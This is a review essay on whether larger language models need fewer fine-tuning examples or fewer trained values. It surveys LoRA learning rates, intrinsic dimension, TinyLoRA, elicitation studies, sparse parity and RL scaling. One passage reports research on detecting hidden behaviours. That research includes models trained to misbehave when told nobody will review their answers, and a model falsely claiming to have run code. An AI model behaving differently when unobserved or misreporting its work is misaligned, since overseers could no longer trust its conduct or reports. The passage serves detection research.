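Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) provide some of the cleaner evidence on size in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* They compared five sizes of BERT, from two layers to the 24 of BERT-large, and tuned the training settings separately for each combination of model and dataset size. The larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given accuracy on all three kinds of task tested (sentiment, sentence inference and finding answers in a passage).

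That advantage didn't always extend to unfamiliar data. Liu and colleagues compared models that were equally accurate on the kind of data they had trained on. Larger models were more accurate on other kinds of data, on average, only in sentiment tasks. Even there, after training on single sentences from film reviews, larger models scored higher than smaller ones on more such sentences but no higher on whole reviews. A developer who tests a behaviour only on prompts like the training examples could therefore overestimate how much a larger model helps.

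Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, covered a much wider range of sizes with far fewer examples. They fine-tuned seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all of which Meta had pre-trained on the same data. The training sets had between 2 and 128 examples, with ten different sets of each size. On RTE and MNLI, accuracy rose with model size. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, there was no clear trend. With 16 examples, only 10 of the 70 models fine-tuned on QQP beat always giving the most common answer, and because so few had learned the task, these results are weak evidence about the effect of size.

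The team also tested the RTE and MNLI models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to catch models that judge by shared words. More training data improved the smallest models on their own task but hardly at all on HANS, while the larger models improved on both. This suggests the small models were learning a shortcut. A few hundred examples may therefore be enough for a small model to appear competent without learning the intended rule.

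Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) reached a more sceptical conclusion about size in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*. They counted how many labelled examples a small fine-tuned model needed to beat other models on eight classification tasks. At least on AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics, the smaller opponent was harder to beat. BERT-base needed about 550 examples to overtake a fine-tuned Flan-T5 base (about 250 million parameters), but only about 100 to overtake the better of two fine-tuned 7B models, Mistral and Zephyr.

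These models differed in much more than size. Google had already trained Flan-T5 on a large collection of labelled language tasks, so the model probably started at a high level. Pecher and colleagues also developed their prompt on Mistral-7B and used it for every model, and they ran the 7B models with weights compressed to four bits. Of the two encoders they fine-tuned, BERT and RoBERTa, the larger RoBERTa generally reached the break-even points with fewer examples, although BERT was ahead with the very smallest training sets. Even this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of parameter count, because RoBERTa base has the same number of layers as BERT-base and differs mainly in having had much more pre-training.

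The study is more useful for showing how much chance can affect the number of examples needed. Each fine-tuned encoder's score was an average over 100 runs with different data splits and choices of examples. On average, encoders needed two to three times as many examples to win even after allowing for variation between runs. In the most extreme case, BERT's break-even point against prompted 7B models on BoolQ rose from 500 examples to 8,000. A study that trains each model once on one sample of 100 examples could easily rank two sizes in the wrong order.

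Results can also depend on whether a study uses prompting. A prompted model answers through its existing word predictions, for example by giving "yes" or "no" to a question. The alternative is to add a new output layer that starts from random values. Liu and colleagues found that prompting needed fewer examples, but the difference was gone by about 1,000 examples for sentence inference and about 130 for sentiment. Below those levels, comparing a prompted large model with a small one that has a new output layer doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of method.

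### How one shared setting can reverse a comparison

It seems fair to give every model the same learning rate and the same number of passes, but the best values depend on size. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. Thinking Machines searched for the best rate on 14 Llama and Qwen models and fitted the formula

learning rate = M · (2000/h)^p,

where h is the model's width, M is a constant and p is an exponent. If p were 0.5, a model four times as wide would need half the learning rate. The fitted exponent was different for Llama and Qwen, so a rule worked out on one family may be wrong for the other.

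The constant M is 1 for full fine-tuning and was fitted at 9.8 for LoRA, so LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times higher. The width exponent was the same for both methods. In runs of under about 100 steps, the best multiplier seems to be nearer 15, though the evidence is only anecdotal. One of LoRA's two factors starts at zero, so changes to the other have almost no effect at first, and a short run spends much of its time in this slow phase. Runs this short are common with few examples, since five passes over 200 examples in batches of 16 take only 65 steps.

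Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide for users of its training service, warns that people often keep their full fine-tuning learning rate when they switch to LoRA and then conclude that LoRA works poorly. The same mistake can hide the benefit of a larger model. Pecher and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 both for full fine-tuning of Flan-T5 and for LoRA on the 7B models. If that rate suited full fine-tuning, it was probably about ten times too low for LoRA, so the larger models may have been undertrained.

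Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues used the same learning rate and 40 passes over the training data for every OPT model from 125M to 30B. After fine-tuning on 16 examples from RTE, the 30B model averaged about 5 points below the 13B model on HANS. With 16 examples from MNLI, it averaged about 4 points below. The shared learning rate is a plausible cause, but scores varied so much between training sets that chance could also explain the drop.

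Advice on these settings is still changing. An earlier version of the *LoRA Primer* recommended a learning rate for LoRA 20 to 100 times higher than for full fine-tuning, depending on model size, while the current version recommends about 10 times at every size. Sources also differ somewhat on how the best learning rate depends on LoRA's rank, which sets how many values it trains. Thinking Machines found that when the LoRA update was divided by the rank, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) describes a best rate that shifts whenever the rank changes, and proposes a mathematical framework for predicting the shift.

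The choice of layers matters too, even with very little data. The original LoRA paper recommended training only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. Thinking Machines got clearly better results from training the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold most of the weights, even when both versions trained about the same number of values. LoRA's results also worsened more than those of full fine-tuning when batches were large. Two studies that report using LoRA on 200 examples may therefore have trained their models quite differently.

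The best number of passes also depends on the model. In Kopiczko and colleagues' fixed-step runs, Qwen3-4B did best with 8 passes over 6,400 examples and Qwen3-8B with 16 passes over 3,200. The larger model led by 9 points when each used its best setting, and by 18 when both made 128 passes over 400 examples.

The studies by Kirstain and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues deserve the most weight because they tuned settings for each model size. Both found that larger models did better with the same data. Tuning doesn't completely remove the problem when data is this scarce. Kirstain and colleagues held back a quarter of each dataset to choose the settings, so with a dataset of 32 examples the choice was based on only 8 and was partly luck.

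### Predicting how many examples a task needs

The task often creates more uncertainty than model size about how many examples fine-tuning needs. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. The model improved on some tasks with just 50 examples, but barely improved on others until it had many more. Its accuracy before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of which tasks would need more examples.

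One method is designed to predict how much data a task will need, using only 32 labelled examples. It takes examples from the tenth of the data on which the model is least confident and calculates the gradient for each one. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients, which measures how closely their directions match, and takes the median. If the gradients mostly point in similar directions, training on one example should help with the others, and the task should need less data.

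Je and Raffel summarise each task by the area under its learning curve. The curve runs from 0, the score before fine-tuning, to 1, which is human performance or the best score observed, whichever is higher. The number of examples is on a logarithmic scale that ends at 5,000. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted area is

area = 0.545 × median cosine + 0.310,

and the predicted curve is x^p, where x is the position on the logarithmic scale and p = (1 − area)/area.

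The median cosine averaged 0.21 across the 30 tasks, which gives an area of 0.42 and a p of about 1.36. The model should therefore achieve 80 per cent of the possible improvement with about 1,400 examples, where x is 0.85. The method's average error in the area was 0.086, and an error of that size in either direction would move the estimate to roughly 850 or 2,000 examples. That is precise enough to plan a labelling budget but not to choose between two similar models.

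For a target of 80 per cent, the method led to an average of 748 unnecessary labels per task, compared with 3,209 for labelling 5,000 examples at the outset. It required about one extra training run.

The same approach worked on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, but with different constants. Qwen's were 0.526 and 0.305, almost the same as those of the 8B Llama model. Mistral's were quite different, at 0.797 and 0.357, even though it is closer to Llama in size. The comparison includes only one model from each family, so it can't isolate the effect of size, but it does mean developers need to recalibrate the formula for each new model.

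The predictions are also less reliable when a model never gets close to human performance. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, performance stayed below about 75 per cent of the human level even after 10,000 examples. The method assumes that the model will reach that level within 5,000 examples, so it underestimates the difficulty of tasks that depend on knowledge the model lacks.

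## How small a change to the weights is enough

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but teaching a narrow behaviour rarely requires this. Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, compared BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on eight language tasks. Fine-tuning moved the weights by only 0.001 to 0.027 on their angular measure, on which two unrelated sets of random weights are 0.5 apart. The distance grew with the number of training steps.

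Radiya-Dixit and Wang also adapted BERT to each task by setting some of its weights to zero. They could remove from 1 to 40 per cent of the weights with little loss of performance, though most of these solutions lay much farther from the original weights. A change can therefore be small in distance and still alter many weights. Later work mostly counts how many separate values training has to set, which appears to depend on model size.

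### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured the smallest number of trained values that still gives most of the benefit of full fine-tuning. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the pre-trained weights θ₀, a list of D numbers.
2. Choose a random linear map P that turns d numbers into D numbers, and keep it fixed.
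3. Train only the d numbers, z, starting from zero. The model's weights are then θ = θ₀ + Pz.
4. Repeat with different values of d, and find the smallest one that reaches 90 per cent of the fully fine-tuned model's score.

Every weight can still move, but only in the combinations that P allows. If d is 1, all the weights move together along a single random line. Storing P as an ordinary matrix for RoBERTa-Large with d = 1,000 would take 1.42 terabytes, so the team used a structured random transform that they could apply without storing it as a matrix. In the version below, some of the d values set how strongly the change affects each layer.

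| Model | Values needed, MRPC | Values needed, QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

MRPC is a dataset for training models to judge whether one sentence paraphrases another, with about 3,700 training examples. QQP is for the same task with pairs of questions and has about 363,000. RoBERTa-Large has roughly 355 million parameters, but only 207 values had to be trained for MRPC.

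The 90 per cent threshold is more lenient than it sounds. If full fine-tuning scores 85 per cent on a task where guessing scores 50, the threshold is 76.5 per cent, and reaching it takes only about three-quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

The larger model needed fewer values in all four comparisons within a family. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same trend across more than a dozen pre-trained models, but those models differed in much more than size. RoBERTa-Base needed fewer values than BERT-Large, which is nearly three times as big. Without the layer-by-layer adjustment, BERT-Large needed more values than BERT-Base on MRPC (2,493 against 1,861).

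Longer pre-training, like greater size, lowers a model's intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues pre-trained a RoBERTa-Base model, tested it every 10,000 steps, and found that its intrinsic dimension kept falling on six tasks. The number of trained values needed also depends on the task. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) describes a small image model that needed more trained values to sort pictures into 100 categories than a model of nearly the same size needed for ten.

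### Prompt tuning at different sizes

Prompt tuning, which trains only a few extra input vectors, shows a similar trend. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) tested it on T5 models of five sizes, from 77 million to 11 billion parameters. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the small models did much worse with prompt tuning than with tuning all the weights. The gap narrowed as the models grew and closed at 11 billion parameters.

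A prompt of five vectors for the largest model contains 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 trained values. Each vector is as wide as the model, so a prompt of the same length has more trained values in a larger model. This result therefore shows only that larger models need fewer trained values relative to their size, whereas the intrinsic dimension results show that they need fewer in total.

### Thirteen trained values

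Morris and colleagues went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition, which breaks W into pairs of input and output directions and ranks them by strength. TinyLoRA keeps the strongest r pairs, with r = 2 in the main experiments. Each P is a fixed random r × r matrix, and training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u. The method therefore adjusts how the model combines W's strongest directions.

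Several matrices can share the same trained values. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 matrices that TinyLoRA can adapt, so training one value for every 16 matrices requires 13 values, or 26 bytes. The 3B model has 252 such matrices, so it requires 16 values at the same level of sharing.

Morris and colleagues trained both models with RL on 8,523 hard mathematics problems. Full tuning raised the average score on the six benchmarks by 15.3 points for the 3B model and 14.9 for the 7B model. An update of 16 values raised the 3B model's average by 4.4 points, which is 29 per cent of the gain from full tuning (4.4/15.3). An update of 13 values raised the 7B model's average by 9.8 points, or 66 per cent of the gain from full tuning (9.8/14.9). The table gives the corresponding percentages for the larger updates.

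| Trained values, 3B | Gain recovered, 3B | Trained values, 7B | Gain recovered, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29% | 13 | 66% |
| 63 | 47% | 49 | 62% |
| 252 | 80% | 196 | 87% |
| 504 | 88% | 392 | 95% |
| 8,064 | 82% | 6,272 | 91% |
| 129,024 | 93% | 100,352 | 96% |

The larger model has a big advantage only when the update is extremely small. With a few hundred values, the two models differ by no more than about 7 percentage points. The first row is less certain than it looks because two of the six benchmarks, AIME and AMC, have only 30 and 40 problems. Without them, the 3B model recovers 34 per cent and the 7B model 53 per cent. Morris and colleagues also took the untrained and fully tuned scores from another team's paper, so differences in set-up could affect these percentages.

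Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer values to reach 95 per cent of full performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with trillions of parameters might need only a handful for many tasks, which is a long extrapolation. Size also can't be the whole explanation. With 196 values, Qwen2.5-Math-7B recovered only 29 per cent of its gain, while the general 7B model recovered 87 per cent. The two models have the same number of parameters but were trained differently. At this update size, the difference in training mattered far more than the difference between 3B and 7B.

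The paper gives two baselines for the 7B model on GSM8K, each from a different experiment. In the first, RL on GSM8K itself raised the score from 76 to 91 per cent with 13 values and to 95 per cent with 120. In the second, which used harder problems, the model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before training, 91.8 with 13 values and 91.7 with full tuning. So 13 values matched full tuning there, but full tuning had added only 3.5 points.

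### Why supervised tuning needed larger updates

TinyLoRA worked much less well with supervised fine-tuning than with RL. Supervised fine-tuning raised the GSM8K score from the same 76 per cent baseline to 83 per cent with 13 values and 84 per cent with 120. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

Their explanation is based on how much information the model has to store under each method. A worked solution contains the reasoning that leads to the answer, but also incidental choices of wording and layout. The supervised loss treats every token as equally important, so a small update uses much of its limited capacity to store details that don't affect the answer.

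In RL, the reward only indicates whether each of the model's own solutions is right or wrong. The rewards for four attempts at a problem carry at most four bits of information. The attempts also contain incidental details, but these don't consistently correlate with success, so their effects tend to cancel out over many samples.

This remains a hypothesis. The supervised runs used solutions that the model hadn't written, while the RL runs used the model's own, so the runs differed in the source of the text as well as the training method. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on a model's own outputs might behave differently.

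Supervised training doesn't always need a large update either. Aghajanyan and colleagues used it to get their result with 207 values. But each MRPC example has only a yes-or-no label, which carries at most one bit and has no incidental wording to learn. So the length and variety of the example responses may matter as much as the choice between supervised training and RL.

### Eliciting a behaviour and teaching one

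An update of thirteen numbers can't store much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mostly changed its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions. Qwen may also have seen similar problems during pre-training, which could explain why it responds to smaller updates than Llama.

In an influential paper, *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of comparisons. The researchers proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. The result showed how much a small dataset could elicit from a large model, but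 it didn't rule out that fine-tuning can teach a model something new.

Test scores alone can't show whether fine-tuning has brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. A model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score, and both can improve with more data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out this problem and proposes measuring how many bits of useful, generalisable information the model takes in during training. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer in any of 1,024 formats. A single example that identifies the right one removes ten bits of uncertainty, and the model can use that information on every later prompt.

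Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, estimated how many parameters must be trained to elicit a model's latent capabilities. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. Recovery followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew, and this held across several model sizes and families.

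In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used the same principle to detect behaviours that a model rarely shows. They trained a random fraction of the available parameters for 100 steps and compared the result with training all of them. Gemma 3 27B sometimes produces apparently distressed responses late in long conversations. Training 5 per cent of the parameters on 450 such responses brought out the behaviour about as strongly as training all of them. Two control behaviours, answering in modern Greek and constantly referring to birds, needed at least 25 per cent.

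These are percentages of a LoRA adapter's parameters, so the change was much smaller than 5 per cent of Gemma's weights. The 5 per cent figure is uncertain, since another experiment in the same paper gives 15 to 25 per cent for the same distressed behaviour. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed a similar contrast. With 5 per cent of the adapter trained, the model's score for falsely claiming to have run code was 64 per cent of its score with the full adapter, while its scores for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs stayed at zero.

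Not all the control behaviours were new abilities, because Gemma can already write Greek. The difference seems to have been how inclined the model already was to behave in a given way. Kane and colleagues tested this more directly with pairs of Qwen3-8B models. One model in each pair had learned to misbehave when told that nobody would review its answers, while the other always behaved well. When both then trained on open examples of the bad behaviour with 5 per cent of the parameters, the first model picked it up faster in all five pairs. Since the models in each pair were the same size, their earlier training must explain the difference.

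A small update doesn't prove that the model already had the behaviour. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained one vector for each layer and added the same vectors to the model's activations for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this "shift adapter" averaged 74.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.5 for LoRA and 62.0 for the models before fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it had about 40,000 trained values, while LoRA had 9.2 million.

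Gröger and colleagues also tested arbitrary rules that a model could not have learned beforehand, such as a letter cipher and a table pairing words with answers. The shift adapter learned these as well as LoRA did, so even a small update can store something new. They suggest that the update added the table to a model that could already use one after pre-training.

Larger models showed no clear advantage with updates of this size. The shift adapter stayed within about one percentage point of LoRA on every model, from 0.5 billion to about 26 billion parameters. The amount of pre-training mattered more than model size. After 9 billion tokens of pre-training, OLMo-2-7B could learn to write in 40 to 42 of 42 non-Latin scripts with LoRA, but in only 7 or 8 with a shift adapter. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well.

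### How common improvements are near the original weights

If a larger model needs only a small adjustment, random changes to its weights might sometimes be enough. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding random noise to every weight. They defined the density of solutions as

δ(m) = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m,

where θ is the set of pre-trained weights, s is the model's score on a task, ε is the noise and m is the improvement required. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 for each weight.

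Density rose steadily across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B parameters. In a separate test, Gan and Isola generated thousands of altered copies of a model, kept the 50 that scored best on a small training set, and combined their answers by vote. This did not improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1B parameters and helped the 0.5B Qwen model only slightly, but the gains grew quickly from about 1.5B.

The total length of a random change grows with the square root of the number of weights, so the same noise per weight moved the 32B model about eight times as far as the 0.5B model. This makes the sizes harder to compare directly. Some of the gains also came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. When a 3B model went through this procedure on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the improvement came from putting correct answers in the required format, and 12.3 from solving problems it had previously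 got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, showed that the voting results don't require changing the weights. They left the model frozen and added a fixed random bias to its next-token scores, then selected the best versions and had them vote. On MATH-500, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent for random weight changes under the same search budget. Under the original protocol, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 model-task combinations.

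Dufour and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from generating varied answers, selecting good versions and voting. Their result makes the voting gains weaker evidence about the surrounding weights, but it doesn't account for the density measurements, which come from scoring one altered model at a time. Their language experiments also stopped at 7B, while Gan and Isola measured density up to 32B.

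Random search looks much less useful for narrow behaviours. When Gröger and colleagues tried it on nine behaviours, including answering in a given language or persona, it found an improvement that held up on new prompts in only 8 of 18 models. The three behaviours that tolerated the least variation in a trained shift did not improve in any model. A developer who wants a particular behaviour would still do better to train for it.

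### Do fewer trained values mean fewer examples?

It is tempting to conclude that if a larger model needs fewer trained values, it must also need fewer examples. Compression bounds give this idea limited support. If training sets d values and each can take r settings, it can produce at most r^d different models. For m independent examples, a standard argument then gives, with 95 per cent probability,

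test error ≤ training error + √[(d ln r + ln 20)/(2m)].

Aghajanyan and colleagues give a bound of the same form, in which the extra error grows with √(d/m), where d is the number of trained values and m is the number of examples. Two models with equal training error get roughly the same guarantee if one has half as many trained values and half as many examples as the other. The total number of parameters in the pre-trained model doesn't appear in the formula.

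With 13 values of 16 bits each, the bound limits the extra error to about 10 percentage points for 7,500 examples, but only to 61 points for 200. With 207 16-bit values and MRPC's 3,700 examples, the limit is about 56 points. A limit that loose is almost useless for a yes-or-no task, where random guessing is wrong only half the time. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so a model with a looser bound may still do just as well in practice.

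The bound applies only to models trained within the small space, so it doesn't cover a fully fine-tuned model, even if 207 values would have been enough. It also assumes that the starting model was produced without the fine-tuning examples, which is false if Qwen's pre-training data included some of the same problems.

The main experiments also did not reduce the number of examples as the models grew. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension with each task's full training set, and Morris and colleagues trained on thousands of problems. Their trends show that larger models can use the same data with fewer trained values, but not that they need less data.

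A behaviour that fits in a small update does not always need little training data. A small update can store the letter cipher, but if each of the 26 letters has an arbitrary replacement, a model needs examples covering at least 25 of them to learn the whole rule. Neither a larger model nor a more compact update can supply the missing pairs. For Gemma's control behaviours, by contrast, 450 examples were enough to train the behaviour, but 5 per cent of the adapter's parameters was too few.

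Fine-tuning may still need both few trained values and few examples when the model already has most of the behaviour. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that a few bits of information in a single example can sometimes bring out much of a model's maximum performance, while teaching a new ability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. If larger models already have more abilities that fine-tuning can bring out, they should often need both smaller updates and fewer examples. But they would need fewer examples because of what they had already learned, so they may not have this advantage when a behaviour is as new to them as it is to a small model.

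## Whether larger models learn hard functions more efficiently

Most of the advantage larger models have shown so far comes from what they learned in pre-training. The claim that they learn complex functions more efficiently is broader, because it also covers functions that are new to models of every size.

A function can be complex in several ways. The output may depend on how different parts of the prompt interact, as when a customer gets a refund only if the order was late, the item was not on sale and the claim came within a month. Reaching the output may take many steps of reasoning, each relying on the one before. Or the examples may cover only a few cases, so the model has to find a rule that also works for the others.

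Size could also help for different reasons. A larger model can represent functions that a smaller one can't. When both can represent a function, training may be more likely to find it in the larger one. A larger model may also have learned more useful component skills in pre-training, such as date arithmetic, so it has less to learn in fine-tuning. Published models can differ in all of these ways at once. Small networks that start from random weights have no pre-training, so researchers can use them to study how training finds a function on its own.

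### Sparse parity

Sparse parity is a standard test of this kind. In a six-bit example, a string has the label 1 if positions 2, 3 and 5 contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The string 011010 has three ones in those positions, so its label is 1. Changing position 3 gives 010010, which has two ones there, so its label is 0. Changing position 1, 4 or 6 doesn't affect the label. The network is given only strings and their labels, and has to learn which positions matter. In general, the strings have n bits, of which k matter.

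Knowing only some of the relevant positions doesn't help predict the label. Of the strings with a one in position 2, exactly half have the label 1, and fixing position 3 as well doesn't change this. The network therefore can't find the relevant positions one at a time by looking for correlations with the label. With 200 bits and three relevant positions, there are about 1.3 million candidate sets. A few dozen examples should be enough to identify the right set, but finding it may mean checking a large share of the candidates.

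Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, proved a limit on how well gradient training can do this when the gradients are noisy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, there are parity functions on which training has at most a probability δ of making any progress unless

r · T · m / δ > ½ · C(n, k),

where r is the number of parameters, T the number of training steps, m the number of examples and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k positions from n. So a shortage of examples might be offset by more parameters or more steps. The inequality is only a necessary condition, but Edelman and colleagues also proved that certain two-layer networks can trade width for data.

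A wider network can learn the rule from fewer examples because each unit starts with random connections, and having more units makes it more likely that at least one starts with strong connections to all the relevant inputs. Suppose the rule depends on k = 4 of n = 100 inputs, and each unit starts with strong connections to s = 10 inputs. The chance that these ten include all four relevant inputs is roughly (s/n)^k, or 1 in 10,000. Ignoring constants, a unit that starts this way needs on the order of s^(k−1) = 1,000 examples to separate the relevant inputs from the rest, while a unit connected to every input needs n^(k−1), or a million. A network with ten units will almost certainly have no unit whose ten inputs include all four relevant ones, but a network with 100,000 units should have about ten. A narrow network can also learn the rule if it gets enough examples, so capacity isn't the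 obstacle.

Edelman and colleagues tested this in about 200,000 training runs, using inputs of 50 to 300 bits, of which three or four were relevant, widths from 10 to 100,000 units and datasets from 100 to a million examples. In every setting, greater width raised the share of successful runs or left it unchanged. Wider networks also needed fewer examples and fewer training steps. Adding data helped less reliably, and some narrow networks succeeded less often as the dataset grew. On 16 real classification datasets, cut down to various sizes, wider networks also did better in almost every case.

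The team chose the learning rate and other settings for a network with 10,000 units and used them at every width, which may have put the narrow networks at a disadvantage. The experiments also differ greatly from fine-tuning a pre-trained model, where the counterpart of a lucky unit would be an internal feature that already responds to nearly the right combination of inputs. A larger model plausibly has more of these features, but the parity experiments don't test that. According to theoretical results, networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values can't learn sparse parity from few examples, however wide they are, because their features hardly change. Fine-tuning with very small updates might run into a similar limit if no existing feature is close to what the behaviour requires.

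### Learning from worked solutions

A function that takes many reasoning steps isn't necessarily hard for a small model. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen models, without fine-tuning, on long chains of simple if-then rules about random symbols. Most models still reached the right conclusion after 128 steps, though one 8B reasoning model's accuracy fell to 70 per cent. The larger models showed the same overall pattern as the small ones.

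Learning to reason at length from examples seems to depend more on size. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models from 0.5B to 70B on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared training on long solutions, with a lot of checking and backtracking, with training on short, direct ones. They also compared solutions from a 72B teacher model with solutions from a 3B one. The table gives the average score on five mathematics benchmarks for the Qwen2.5 models.

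| Model | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Models up to 3B did better with short solutions, while those from 7B up did better with long ones. The Llama models switched between 3B and 8B. Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the mathematical knowledge to follow the longer solutions. In support of this, long solutions put a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics at a much smaller disadvantage than the general 1.5B model. A mix of one long solution for every four short ones also helped the 3B model, which scored 45.9, better than with either kind alone.

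These comparisons lack the models' scores before fine-tuning. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated the Qwen experiments with the same code and data and added those scores. In most cases, fine-tuning had made the model worse. The table therefore mostly compares how much harm different solutions did, and it is weak evidence about how well models of different sizes learn. The cause of the harm is unclear, but the models may have trained for too long, since runs with fewer updates did less damage. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that long solutions produce larger gradients, which could add to the problem.

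Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 tasks on which the teachers clearly outperformed the students, so there was more to learn. Fine-tuning usually helped on these tasks. If long solutions were too hard for small models, the smallest students should have done better with short ones, but they did so on only two of the ten tasks where fine-tuning worked. The smallest students did better with a weaker 14B teacher than with a 72B one on eight of eleven tasks. But wherever the teachers differed a lot in performance, the stronger one was at least as good a choice, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more examples. Most of these results come from single runs with small test sets.

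Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, recorded the starting scores of nine models from 0.5B to 14B, then fine-tuned them on between 8,000 and 220,000 long solutions. With 8,000 examples, accuracy fell in models of every size, from 50 to 45 per cent in the 14B Qwen2.5 model and to about a quarter of its original level in Gemma 3 1B. The 14B model was well above its starting score by 16,000 examples, and the 1.5B model was slightly above its own by 32,000. Two of the smallest models were still below their starting scores after 220,000 examples, with the 0.5B Qwen model down from 14 to 11 per cent and Gemma 3 1B from 24 to 15.

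This is better evidence that larger models need fewer examples for a hard function, although all nine models shared the same training settings. It also shows that a model can learn the style of careful reasoning long before it reasons any better. After 8,000 examples, the Qwen models paused to reconsider a step in about 75 per cent of their answers, up from below 5 per cent. Their answers had become much longer, but their reasoning had not yet improved.

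Longer answers leave more room for mistakes. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects an error, it completes 20 steps correctly 82 per cent of the time and 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems of 5 to 15 operations. After training on 8,000 long solutions, the 7B Qwen model's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy fell by 30 per cent. Models can complete 128 steps of clean logic because each step is so simple that they hardly ever get one wrong. Larger models may therefore do better on long problems largely because they are more reliable at each step.

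### Reinforcement learning at different sizes

The RL studies below mostly use an algorithm called GRPO. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the update depends on how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt fails eight times in a row 92 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a model with a 30 per cent chance. So a model that starts out stronger can learn from many more of the same problems.

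Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured the effect of size across the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5B to 72B, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They found that

log L = −k(N) · log X + E(N),

where L is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong, X is either the amount of training data or the amount of compute, and E(N) sets the level of the line for each size. The slope k(N), which they call learning efficiency, depends on size:

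k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

It rises towards a maximum, K_max, and reaches half that maximum when the model has N₀ parameters. For base models and training data, one fit gives K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 11.5 billion. The table shows what those values imply.

| Model | Slope k(N) | Fall in failures from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.006 | 1% |
| 3B | 0.028 | 6% |
| 7B | 0.051 | 11% |
| 14B | 0.074 | 16% |
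| 32B | 0.099 | 20% |
| 72B | 0.116 | 24% |

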